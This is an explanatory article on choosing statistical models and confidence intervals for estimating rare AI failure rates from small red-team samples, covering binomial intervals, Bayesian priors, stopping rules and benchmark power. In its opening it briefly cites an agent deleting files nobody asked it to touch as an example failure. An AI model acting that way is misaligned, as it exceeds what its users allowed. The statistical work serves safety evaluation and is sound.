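# Choosing statistical model complexity when estimating rare failure rates from small evaluation samples

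## What is being estimated, and what makes a model complex?

Estimating a rare failure rate means working out how often an AI system does something it should never do, from a test in which it did so a handful of times or not at all. The failure might be usable instructions for a weapon, or an agent deleting files nobody asked it to touch. Evaluators often look for such failures by red teaming, which means writing or searching for inputs meant to provoke the failure, sending them to the system and scoring the responses. These tests contain far fewer queries than the system will receive in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts 520 prompts in AdvBench and 400 in HarmBench, two widely cited public test sets. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries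 a day. Larger tests would help, but according to the review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), the cost of running the largest models limits sample size.

When a sample contains few failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the statistical model, meaning the assumptions that connect the count of failures to a rate. An evaluator can assume one rate for every prompt, a separate rate for each kind of harm, or something in between.

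### The running example

Suppose an evaluator writes 600 prompts to provoke failure, 50 in each of 12 harm categories, and collects one response to each. Two responses fail in category A, one fails in category B, and none fail in the other ten categories. These prompts form a red-team sample, which may be quite different from the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs the system will receive in use.

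A trial is the unit in the denominator, here one prompt with its single response. The failure rate is the probability that one trial, under stated conditions, ends in the failure that the evaluator counts. If an expert sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial, because the probes are not independent and the repeatable unit is the whole campaign. Kaur also stresses that the rate depends on the method of provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, as well as on the AI system. In the example, a stricter judge might count five failures where a lenient one counted three, with no change in the system.

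### Four quantities the example could serve to estimate

The simplest quantity to estimate is the failure rate per response, averaged over prompts and over the randomness in the system's replies. Three failures in 600 responses give an estimate of 0.5%.

A second target is the share of prompts that can produce a failure. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one attempt and not on the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given prompt produces a failure its elicitation probability, and they count the prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. A threshold is necessary because they found many prompts with small but non-zero probabilities, often under 1%.

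Two systems can have the same failure rate per response but different shares of dangerous prompts. Suppose that in one system every prompt fails once in 200 attempts on average, while in another, one prompt in 200 fails every time and the rest never do. Both have a failure rate of 0.5% per response. With the threshold at one half, the share of dangerous prompts is zero in the first system and 0.5% in the second. With only one response per prompt, as in the running example, we cannot distinguish the two systems.

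Kaur found this confusion in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts, but the developers sampled five responses per prompt and scored all 1,640. The 95% interval for the per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. Outsiders cannot calculate the per-response rate because the card does not give the number of failing responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, that number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the observed per-response rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

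The third target is the failure rate in one category. An evaluator who cares most about category A has observed two failures in 50 trials, or 4%. The other 550 trials help estimate A's rate only if the evaluator assumes that categories resemble one another.

The last target is the chance of at least one failure in a million uses. If use *i* fails with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, independently of the others, this chance is 1 − ∏(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). At a failure rate of 0.5% per use, at least one failure is practically certain. To reduce the chance to 1%, the average failure rate would have to be about one in a hundred million, and a test of 600 prompts provides almost no information about rates that low.

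Each of these quantities must also be defined for a particular population of prompts. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates performance on a test's fixed questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty about the wider universe is larger because the evaluator could have drawn a different 600 prompts. Performance in deployment is even harder to infer from the test. Kaur points out that observing no failures on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the evaluator adds an assumption linking the two.

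### Basic terms

The *likelihood* is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown rate. If all 600 trials share one rate, the probability of exactly three failures is 22% when that rate is 0.5%, 9% when it is 1%, and under 0.2% when it is 2%. The data are therefore strong evidence against 2% but only mild evidence against 1%.

An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a guess, such as dividing failures by trials, which gives 0.5% here. We judge an estimator by how it would perform if the test were repeated many times. Suppose that category A truly fails 4% of the time, B 2%, and the rest never. The overall rate would average 0.5% across repetitions, so as an estimator of A's rate it has a *bias*, the gap between its average and the truth, of −3.5 percentage points. The rate observed in A alone has no bias but varies more between repetitions,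 with a standard deviation of 2.8 points against 0.3 for the overall rate. *Variance* is the square of the standard deviation. *Mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, equals squared bias plus variance. It is 12.3 squared percentage points for the overall rate and 7.7 for A's own rate. The ranking would flip if A's true rate were close to the others.

An *upper confidence bound* is a limit calculated from a sample by a procedure whose limits fall above the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. For three failures in 600 independent trials with the same failure rate, the 95% bound is about 1.3%. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular rate is below 1.3%.

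Bayesian methods assign probabilities to values of the unknown rate, starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before the trials. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the trials. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the posterior in the example has a mean of 0.66% and a central 95% *credible interval* from 0.18% to 1.45%. Given the prior and the model, there is a 95% probability that the rate lies in that interval.

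Priors for rates usually come from the Beta family, whose two parameters *a* and *b* act roughly like counts of earlier failures and successes, so their sum measures the prior's strength in trials. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used public evaluation counts to choose a weak Beta prior for an AI system's success rate on a new benchmark, then updated it with at most 31 outcomes.

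### The candidate models

The most rigid candidate is the one-rate model, in which every trial fails independently with the same probability. It uses all 600 trials to estimate a single rate, 0.5%, for every category. It assumes there is no heterogeneity, meaning real differences in failure rate between prompts or categories, so it cannot show that A is worse than the rest even if it is.

Estimating a separate rate for each of the twelve categories removes that assumption. The estimates are 4% for A, 2% for B, and zero for each of the other ten. The model still assumes that trials within a category are independent and share a common rate, but it assumes nothing about how categories relate. However, each estimate rests on only 50 trials, and few people would believe that ten categories of harm can never occur because 50 attempts at each produced no failures.

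Partial pooling sits between the two. It assumes that the twelve rates come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread can be estimated from the data. Each category's estimate then moves from its raw rate towards the common centre, which statisticians call shrinkage. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) describes this as partial sharing of information between groups, which makes the model less prone to fitting noise. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies such models to repeated tests of a single fixed system. One example is the beta-binomial model, in which each test item has its own rate, drawn from a common Beta distribution. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses partial pooling for sparsely observed combinations of benchmark, model and scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent). That analysis had 29,923 observations. The running example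 has only three failures, which provide far less information about how much categories differ, so much of the answer would come from the prior on the spread.

A regression lets the failure rate depend on features of the prompt, such as its language, its length or whether it asks the system to play a role. The usual form, logistic regression, assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of failure. Unlike separate rates for each category, a regression can use data from one category to estimate the rate in another. If role-play prompts fail more often in category A, the model predicts that they also fail more often in category L, unless the evaluator adds a term that lets the effect differ. Mixed models combine regression with partial pooling. NIST reports that in its tests on benchmark data, mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required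 more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

The last candidate is a fitted tail extrapolated beyond the data. Jones and colleagues estimate an elicitation probability for every test prompt, transform these probabilities, and fit a straight line to the ten highest. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability among, say, 90,000 prompts from a test of only 900. This requires the tail to keep its shape far beyond the observed values, and test and deployment prompts to come from the same distribution. It also needs more data than the running example contains, since one pass-or-fail response per prompt gives no usable estimate of that prompt's probability.

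### Why counting parameters misjudges complexity

Model complexity is how freely a model can fit different patterns in the data. Counting free parameters, the unknown numbers estimated from the data, ranks the first two candidates correctly, since they have one and twelve. It misranks partial pooling, which has the same twelve rates plus at least two parameters for the centre and spread of their distribution. Despite the extra parameters, partial pooling fits less freely than twelve separate rates because the common distribution pulls the rates toward its centre.

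A stronger prior constrains the parameters more tightly. The table applies Beta priors centred on 0.5% to the running example. The last column gives the effective number of parameters, a measure from *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit* (Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues, 2002).

| Strength of the prior, in trials | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for each of the other ten | Effective parameters |
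|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate rates) | 4% | 2% | 0% | 12 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.33% | about 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.57% | 0.48% | about 1.5 |
| unlimited (one rate) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |

At a strength of 1,000, the model still contains twelve rates, but 50 trials can barely change any of them, and its estimates are close to those of the one-rate model.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues define the effective number of parameters using the deviance, which is minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood and grows as the fit gets worse. The effective number is the average deviance over the posterior minus the deviance at the posterior mean of the parameters. For *p* groups of equal size with normally distributed data and an unknown common mean, it equals 1 + (*p* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of the information about a group that comes from the group's own data. With *n* trials per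 category and a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, *ρ* is roughly *n*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). For 12 categories of 50 trials each and a prior strength *a* + *b* of 100, *ρ* is roughly 50/150, so the effective number of parameters is 1 + 11/3, or about 4.7.

For rare failures, these figures are only a guide to scale. Spiegelhalter and colleagues warn that the approximation breaks down when data are sparse and the prior is weak, and a prior of strength 100 centred on 0.5% amounts to only half a failure. When their definition is calculated exactly on the log-odds scale with the prior fixed, a category with no failures contributes 0.24 of a parameter, compared with 0.33 under the approximation.

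*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) compares three ways of analysing a classic data set, in which eight New Jersey schools each ran an experiment on coaching for a test. When counting effective parameters, a parameter counts as one if the data alone determine it, as zero if the prior alone does, and as a fraction if both contribute. Separate estimates for each school have 8.0 effective parameters, and a single shared estimate has 1.0. The partially pooled model has 2.8, because the data gave little sign that the schools differed. The count also depends on which measure is used, and two others in the same comparison put the partially pooled model at 1.3 and 1.8.

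A regression's effective size can also be much smaller than its number of coefficients. *On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter* (2016) studies a prior that pulls most coefficients almost to zero while leaving a few nearly untouched, and shows how to set it based on how many features one believes matter. With this prior, an evaluator could include thirty prompt features and still fit a model with an effective size of two or three.

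A model's parameter count can also fall far below its effective degrees of freedom, a standard measure of complexity that tracks how closely the fitted values follow the noise in the observations. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives an example with two observations and two candidate models, each with one parameter. The analyst keeps whichever model fits the data better. The final model has one parameter, but in one simulation the effective degrees of freedom came to about 5,630. When both candidates fit almost equally well, a small change in the noise can switch the choice and make the fitted values jump. Janson and colleagues attribute this partly to a fault in the measure, and argue that degrees of freedom and complexity are not the same thing.

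The extreme figure requires an extreme set-up, but evaluators commonly look at the data before choosing a model. An evaluator might start with one rate, notice the two failures in category A, and then give A its own rate. The evaluator would then report a model with two parameters, but that count omits the search through twelve categories for the one worth splitting off.

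## What do a few trials show about a low failure rate?

The one-rate model has no alternative versions for the evaluator to search through. If its single failure rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* trials is the binomial probability C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials fail. We can calculate the model's implications almost exactly, even for tiny samples. The results are usually a best case, because clustered failures carry less information than independent ones.

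### Zero failures

Each of the ten clean categories had no failures in 50 trials. A system that fails 1% of the time would still have no failures in a given category with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. That probability falls to 22% at a failure rate of 3%, and to under 5% at a failure rate of 6%.

The exact upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean result becomes just improbable enough to rule that rate out. The probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% bound:

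*p*<sub>upper</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 50 trials the bound is 5.8%. If the true rate is higher than that, fewer than one test in twenty comes out clean.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which needs no calculator. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, and ask them to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero. At 30 trials, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. At 600 trials, the two are nearly identical, at 0.5%.

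*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits gives a bound that is more conservative than the stated 5% level implies. In the running example, each of the ten categories has a bound of 5.8%, so averaging them gives a bound of 5.8% on the average rate too. But if all ten rates were that high, the chance of seeing no failures in any category would be 0.05<sup>10</sup>, about one in ten trillion. Treating the same data as 500 trials with no failures gives a bound of 0.6%.

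### Five standard intervals

Once something has failed, evaluators usually report an interval. The textbook version relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With observed rate *p̂* = *k*/*n*, the 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

This formula breaks down for rare failures. With no failures, the estimated error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. With three failures in 600, the interval runs from −0.06% to 1.06%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative. The lower limit is negative whenever *k* is below 1.96² × (1 − *p̂*), or about 3.8, so one, two or three failures in any sizeable test, however large, produce an impossible interval.

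Wilson's interval starts from the same approximation but uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate. It contains every rate *p* within 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the observed rate *p̂*. Its limits are the roots of a quadratic and always lie between 0 and 1. With no failures, the upper limit is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84).

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would. With no failures, the lower limit is zero. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of repeated samples produce an interval containing the true rate.

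The other two intervals are Bayesian. A uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1 and gives Beta(½ + *k*, ½ + *n* − *k*). Both 95% credible intervals leave out 2.5% of the posterior at each end.

The table shows all five intervals for the running example. The last column gives the share of repeated 600-trial tests in which each interval would contain the true failure rate if that rate were exactly 0.5%.

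| 95% interval | 0 failures in 50 | 3 failures in 600 | Coverage at a true rate of 0.5%, 600 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.06% to 1.06% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.17% to 1.46% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.10% to 1.45% | 99% |
| Uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 0.18% to 1.45% | 97% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.001% to 4.9% | 0.14% to 1.33% | 92% |

For 0/50, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 7.1%, higher than the one-sided bound of 5.8%, because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. An evaluator who only needs to know how high the failure rate could be should use the one-sided bound, which is 1.3% for 3/600.

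The four usable methods give nearly the same upper limit when there are three failures, but when there are none, the limit depends considerably on the choice of default prior. For no failures in 50 trials, the one-sided 95% limit is 5.7% under the uniform prior and 3.75% under the Jeffreys prior. If the true rate were 3.8%, about 14% of 50-trial tests would have no failures, and the Jeffreys limit would be too low in all of those tests. Prior evidence about the failure rate could justify a lower limit, but neither default prior contains any such evidence.

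Coverage also jumps as the true rate changes, because the number of failures can only be a whole number. After 600 trials with no failures, the Jeffreys interval extends up to 0.42%, so it contains a true rate of 0.4% but not one of 0.5%. The method's overall coverage is 96% when the true rate is 0.4% and 92% when it is 0.5%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that such erratic behaviour is far more persistent for the normal interval than statisticians had appreciated, and that textbook rules about when that interval is safe are unreliable. It recommends the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples.

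### Simulations with ordinary failure rates

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran the most direct test of these methods for language model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each sample size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

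With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, built by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also had less than their stated coverage. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

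The uniform prior had an advantage here because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis assumed. When the two match, Bayesian intervals are guaranteed to have the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with rates drawn from other distributions. The uniform-prior intervals became too wide in small samples, but this improved quickly with more data.

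A second experiment used grouped questions, as when a reading test asks several questions about one passage, and gave each group its own success rate. Neither the ordinary normal interval nor a version with standard errors adjusted for clustering had the right coverage in small samples. Among the methods compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group did well at every sample size. That model again matched the process that generated the data. It still did well when the researchers changed the distribution of overall success rates, but they didn't change the form of the differences between groups.

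These simulations don't mainly test rare failures. Their rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so only about one simulated system in a hundred fails less than 1% of the time. The lowest fixed failure rate in the additional experiments was 5%, which gives five expected failures in 100 trials, more than the running example produced in 600. The 92.5% coverage is also an average, and coverage is worse at extreme rates. For 100 trials at a failure rate of exactly 5%, the binomial formula gives the normal interval a coverage of about 88%.

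### Simulations with rare failures

In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, Bai and Lam (2024) set the true probability at one in a million and chose sample sizes at which the expected number of events, *np*, ranged from 5 to 100. They simulated 100,000 experiments for each sample size.

| Expected events (*np*) | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
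|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

Even with a sample of five million, in which five events were expected, the normal interval missed the true rate 13% of the time. Nearly all the misses came from samples with two or fewer events. In these samples, both the estimated rate and its estimated error were too low, so the whole interval fell below the true rate. An evaluator who saw few failures by luck would therefore report too low a rate with too much confidence.

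Bai and Lam also point out that a common check on the normal approximation is circular. An analyst who sees 30 events may conclude that *np* is about 30 and that the approximation is therefore safe, but inferring the expected count from the observed one already relies on an approximation of this kind. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval when coverage must be guaranteed, and the Wilson interval otherwise.

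They defend the normal interval on one point, using two cruder intervals with guaranteed coverage that they derive. The normal upper limit differs from that of one of these intervals by an amount of order 1/*n*. Relative to the observed rate, that gap is proportional to one over the number of failures, so the result is reassuring with a hundred failures but much less so with three.

### Why the number of failures governs precision

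The standard deviation of the observed rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(*np*) for small *p*. Since *np* is the expected number of failures, three failures in 600 trials and three in six million give estimates with roughly the same relative error, even though the second estimate is ten thousand times lower.

The table shows how slowly precision improves. The interval columns give the exact 95% limits as multiples of the observed rate, for large samples.

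| Failures observed | Relative error | Lower limit | Upper limit | Trials needed on average at a rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.03 | 5.6 | 200 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.21 | 2.9 | 600 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 | 1.8 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 18% | 0.67 | 1.4 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 20,000 |

With three failures, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about fourteen times the lower one. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within a relative error of 10% takes about 20,000 trials, and a rate of one in a million would take 100 million. A small absolute error can be misleading. A test with no failures in 10,000 trials shows that the rate is below about 0.03%, but not whether it is 0.01% or a thousand times less.

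### How stopping rules change the estimate

Red-teamers may test until the first failure instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. If the first failure comes on trial *N*, the natural estimate of the failure rate is 1/*N*, but this estimate is too high on average. If the true rate is *p*, the average estimate over repeated tests is *p* ln(1/*p*)/(1 − *p*). For a true rate of 0.5%, that average is 2.7%, more than five times too high. Most of the bias comes from tests that happen to fail early, since a failure on the tenth trial gives an estimate of 10%.

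The stopping rule also changes the confidence bound. Suppose the first failure comes on trial 200. If the evaluator had planned exactly 200 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. If the evaluator had planned to stop at the first failure, the bound would be 1 − 0.05<sup>1/199</sup>, or 1.5%. Under that plan a failure was certain to come eventually, so the evidence against a high rate is the 199 clean trials before it.

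A Bayesian who uses the same prior gets the same answer whether the number of trials was fixed in advance or testing stopped at the first failure, because the two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. The blog post *First time seeing a rare event* applies the Jeffreys prior to a first event on observation *N* and gets a 95% interval from about 0.1/*N* to 4.7/*N*, or 0.05% to 2.3% for *N* = 200. After *N* clean trials, the Jeffreys interval reaches only about 2.5/*N*, so one failure nearly doubles the upper limit. Strictly, the Jeffreys method derives its prior from the sampling plan, and the prior for a plan that stops at the first failure would give a smaller upper limit.

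Waiting for more than one failure makes the estimate much more reliable. Bai and Lam simulated experiments that stopped at a target number of events. With a target of five, the normal interval covered the true rate 95.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% when the sample size was fixed and five events were expected. Stopping at a target rules out the samples with zero, one or two events, which cause most of the misses. The exact interval for this design had very close to 95% coverage, while Wilson's fell to 92.5%, so the best default depends on the stopping rule. The drawback is that the test has no fixed length. At a failure rate of 0.5%, reaching five failures takes 1,000 trials on average, and at one in a million it takes five million.

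Extending a test because of a disappointing result is more troublesome. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%. With no failures, 299 trials are enough to bring the 95% bound below 1%. If one failure appears, the evaluator continues to 473 trials, which are enough with a single failure. Each bound is valid for a test of fixed length. But if the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of passing at one of the two checks is 7.6%, not 5%, and further extensions would raise it. The evaluator can avoid this by setting the checks in advance and using stricter limits at each.

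Automated stopping rules have a related problem with rare events. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software library from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once a Bayesian credible interval is narrow enough. In nine validation settings, with 200 items and ten repetitions each, optstop cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed scores by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. The target width in these tests was five percentage points, so an interval could meet the target and still be ten times as wide as the failure rate in the running example.

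In a simpler model with one rate, a uniform prior and the library's default 97% interval, a target width of five percentage points stops the test after about 80 trials if none fail. A system with a 0.5% failure rate has a two-in-three chance of reaching that point without a failure. Pilditch recognises this risk, and when the estimated rate is under 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In the simpler model, this postpones stopping to about 415 trials without a failure, and the same system has a one-in-eight chance of getting that far. None of the nine main validation settings triggered the safeguard, since even the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

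### How far a clean result should change beliefs

An upper bound shows which rates the data make implausible, but a decision often turns on whether a system is acceptably safe. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate *p* and an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is usually one half. The evidence from *n* clean trials is the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can shift those odds within a given testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a result with no failures.

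Suppose an evaluator thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. Fifty trials without a failure give Λ = 0.78, which lowers the probability of the 1% rate only from 50% to 44%. Six hundred trials without a failure would lower it to about 5%. The running example's three failures in 600 trials lower it to 28%. This result still favours the 0.5% rate, because a 1% rate would have produced six failures on average.

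Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean trials are needed for a given shift in the odds. The requirement is roughly ln(1/*τ*)/(*p*(1 − *r*)), where *τ* is the target likelihood ratio. These are the results for *r* = ½:

| What a clean result would achieve | *p* = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at rate *p* | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
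| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many trials. If the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve the odds that the rate is elevated. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks for rates this low and look for other kinds of evidence.

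An evaluator can decide how much evidence to require by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. If deploying an unsafe system is a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the system is unsafe are even, the evaluator should deploy only if the result cuts those odds at least a hundredfold. At an elevated failure rate of 1%, that takes 915 trials without a failure.

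The required sample size depends heavily on the choice of *r*. Halving the odds of a 1% failure rate takes only 69 trials without a failure if the alternative is zero, but 687 if the alternative is 0.9%. Kaur sets *r* to one half because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Someone considering a range of plausible rates would need a prior over that range instead of over two points.

Under the same framework, a single failure can be reassuring: in a 520-prompt test comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, and no failures multiplies them by 0.77. When one rate is double the other, a 520-prompt test with no failures gives stronger evidence than one with a single failure if the higher rate is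 above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if it is below.

Kaur extends the formula to adaptive red teaming by replacing the two failure rates with a campaign's chances of success against an unsafe system and an acceptable one. If a hypothetical campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% rate. A campaign that would break 90% of both gives no evidence. Measuring these chances requires reference systems known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report such measurements.

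### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur then applied these calculations to eight widely used suites. Sample size was the only input that differed between suites. For this audit, Kaur assumed failure rates based on published estimates and did not measure how often any model fails.

Kaur estimated each suite's power, the probability that it would detect a difference between two models if one failed half as often as the other. At an assumed failure rate of 1%, power ranged from 15% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. AdvBench reached 23% and HarmBench 19%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

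Putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate is easier than comparing two models. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would be unlikely to pass without a failure. None has the 2,995 prompts needed for a 0.1% rate, and a model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. An AdvBench run with no failures still gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, and Kaur recommends reporting that bound instead of merely stating that no failures occurred.

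The assumed rates are not the only reason the power figures call for some caution. Kaur simulated them with a significance test that relies on the normal approximation, which is less accurate when failures are few, and at these rates AdvBench would produce only about five failures for one model and between two and three for the other. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions, so neither measures how often a model produces harmful output. Kaur acknowledges these differences and describes the assumed rates as defensible rather than authoritative.

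The sample-size results also assume roughly independent trials and apply only to the tested distribution of inputs. According to Kaur, an adaptive method whose required number of trials grows more slowly than 1/*p* would overturn the limits for very rare failures. If the assumptions hold, Kaur considers the exact percentages uncertain but the broad contrast robust: current suites are adequate at a failure rate of 1% and inadequate at 0.01%.

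## What can prior information add when nothing has failed?

When a test ends without a failure, prior information affects the estimate more than usual. A Beta prior adds this information as imaginary trials. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior and *k* failures in *n* real trials, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), with mean (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). An evaluator who expects a failure rate of about 1%, and wants that expectation to count for as much as 100 trials, would choose Beta(1, 99), which adds one imaginary failure and 99 imaginary successes.

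The table applies priors centred on 1% to any of the ten clean categories, each with no failures in 50 trials.

| Strength of the prior, in trials | Imaginary failures | 95% upper limit before the test | Mean after 0/50 | 95% upper limit after 0/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.0% | 0.17% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 3.8% | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 3.0% | 0.67% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6% | 0.95% | 1.5% |

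Fifty trials without a failure barely change the strongest prior. The weakest prior ends with the lowest upper limit on the failure rate, even though it looks the most cautious. A Beta prior whose first parameter is far below 1 concentrates its probability near zero, and this one gives a 52% chance, before any testing, that the failure rate is below 0.01%. A prior equivalent to only a few trials can therefore still strongly favor very low failure rates.

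### What a clean result leaves open

Fifty trials without a failure are strong evidence against a failure rate of 10%, but they hardly distinguish between very low rates. The chance of no failures is 95% if the true rate is 0.1%, and 99.5% if it is 0.01%. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards favour 0.01% by only 51 to 49.

The prior determines how belief is spread over the rates that the test cannot distinguish. After 50 clean trials, an evaluator who started with a uniform prior gives a 5% probability to failure rates below 0.1%. Suppose another evaluator starts with belief spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from one in a million to 1, so that a rate below one in 100,000 is as likely as one above 10%. After the same 50 trials, this evaluator gives a 74% probability to rates below 0.1%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and another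 50 clean trials would do little to bring their estimates closer together.

### Where nuclear engineers get their priors

Safety equipment at a single nuclear plant seldom fails, so nuclear risk analysts have long had to estimate rates from almost no failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003) offers several priors for this. An analyst without relevant prior knowledge can use the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an imaginary failure. An analyst who trusts an average rate but little else can use a constrained noninformative prior, which keeps that average and is otherwise as vague as possible. For small probabilities, this also adds about half an imaginary failure, with the number of imaginary trials chosen to match the average. An average of 1% gives roughly the prior of strength 50 in the table above.

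The most informative priors come from populations. If a hundred plants use the same type of pump, the spread of failure rates across those plants is a sensible prior for the next pump. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) lists previous experience with a failure mode in a particular material as one source of priors.

AI evaluators have a less obvious population to draw on. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply the nuclear and aerospace methods to general-purpose AI systems. They note that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine the known failure rates of the parts, but modern AI systems don't divide up this way, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how they behave. They therefore ask assessors for likelihoods in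 coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, with the evidence and assumptions written out. This approach seems right for rare failures, but an assessor cannot choose among the lower bands from 50 failure-free trials alone and has to rely on the other evidence.

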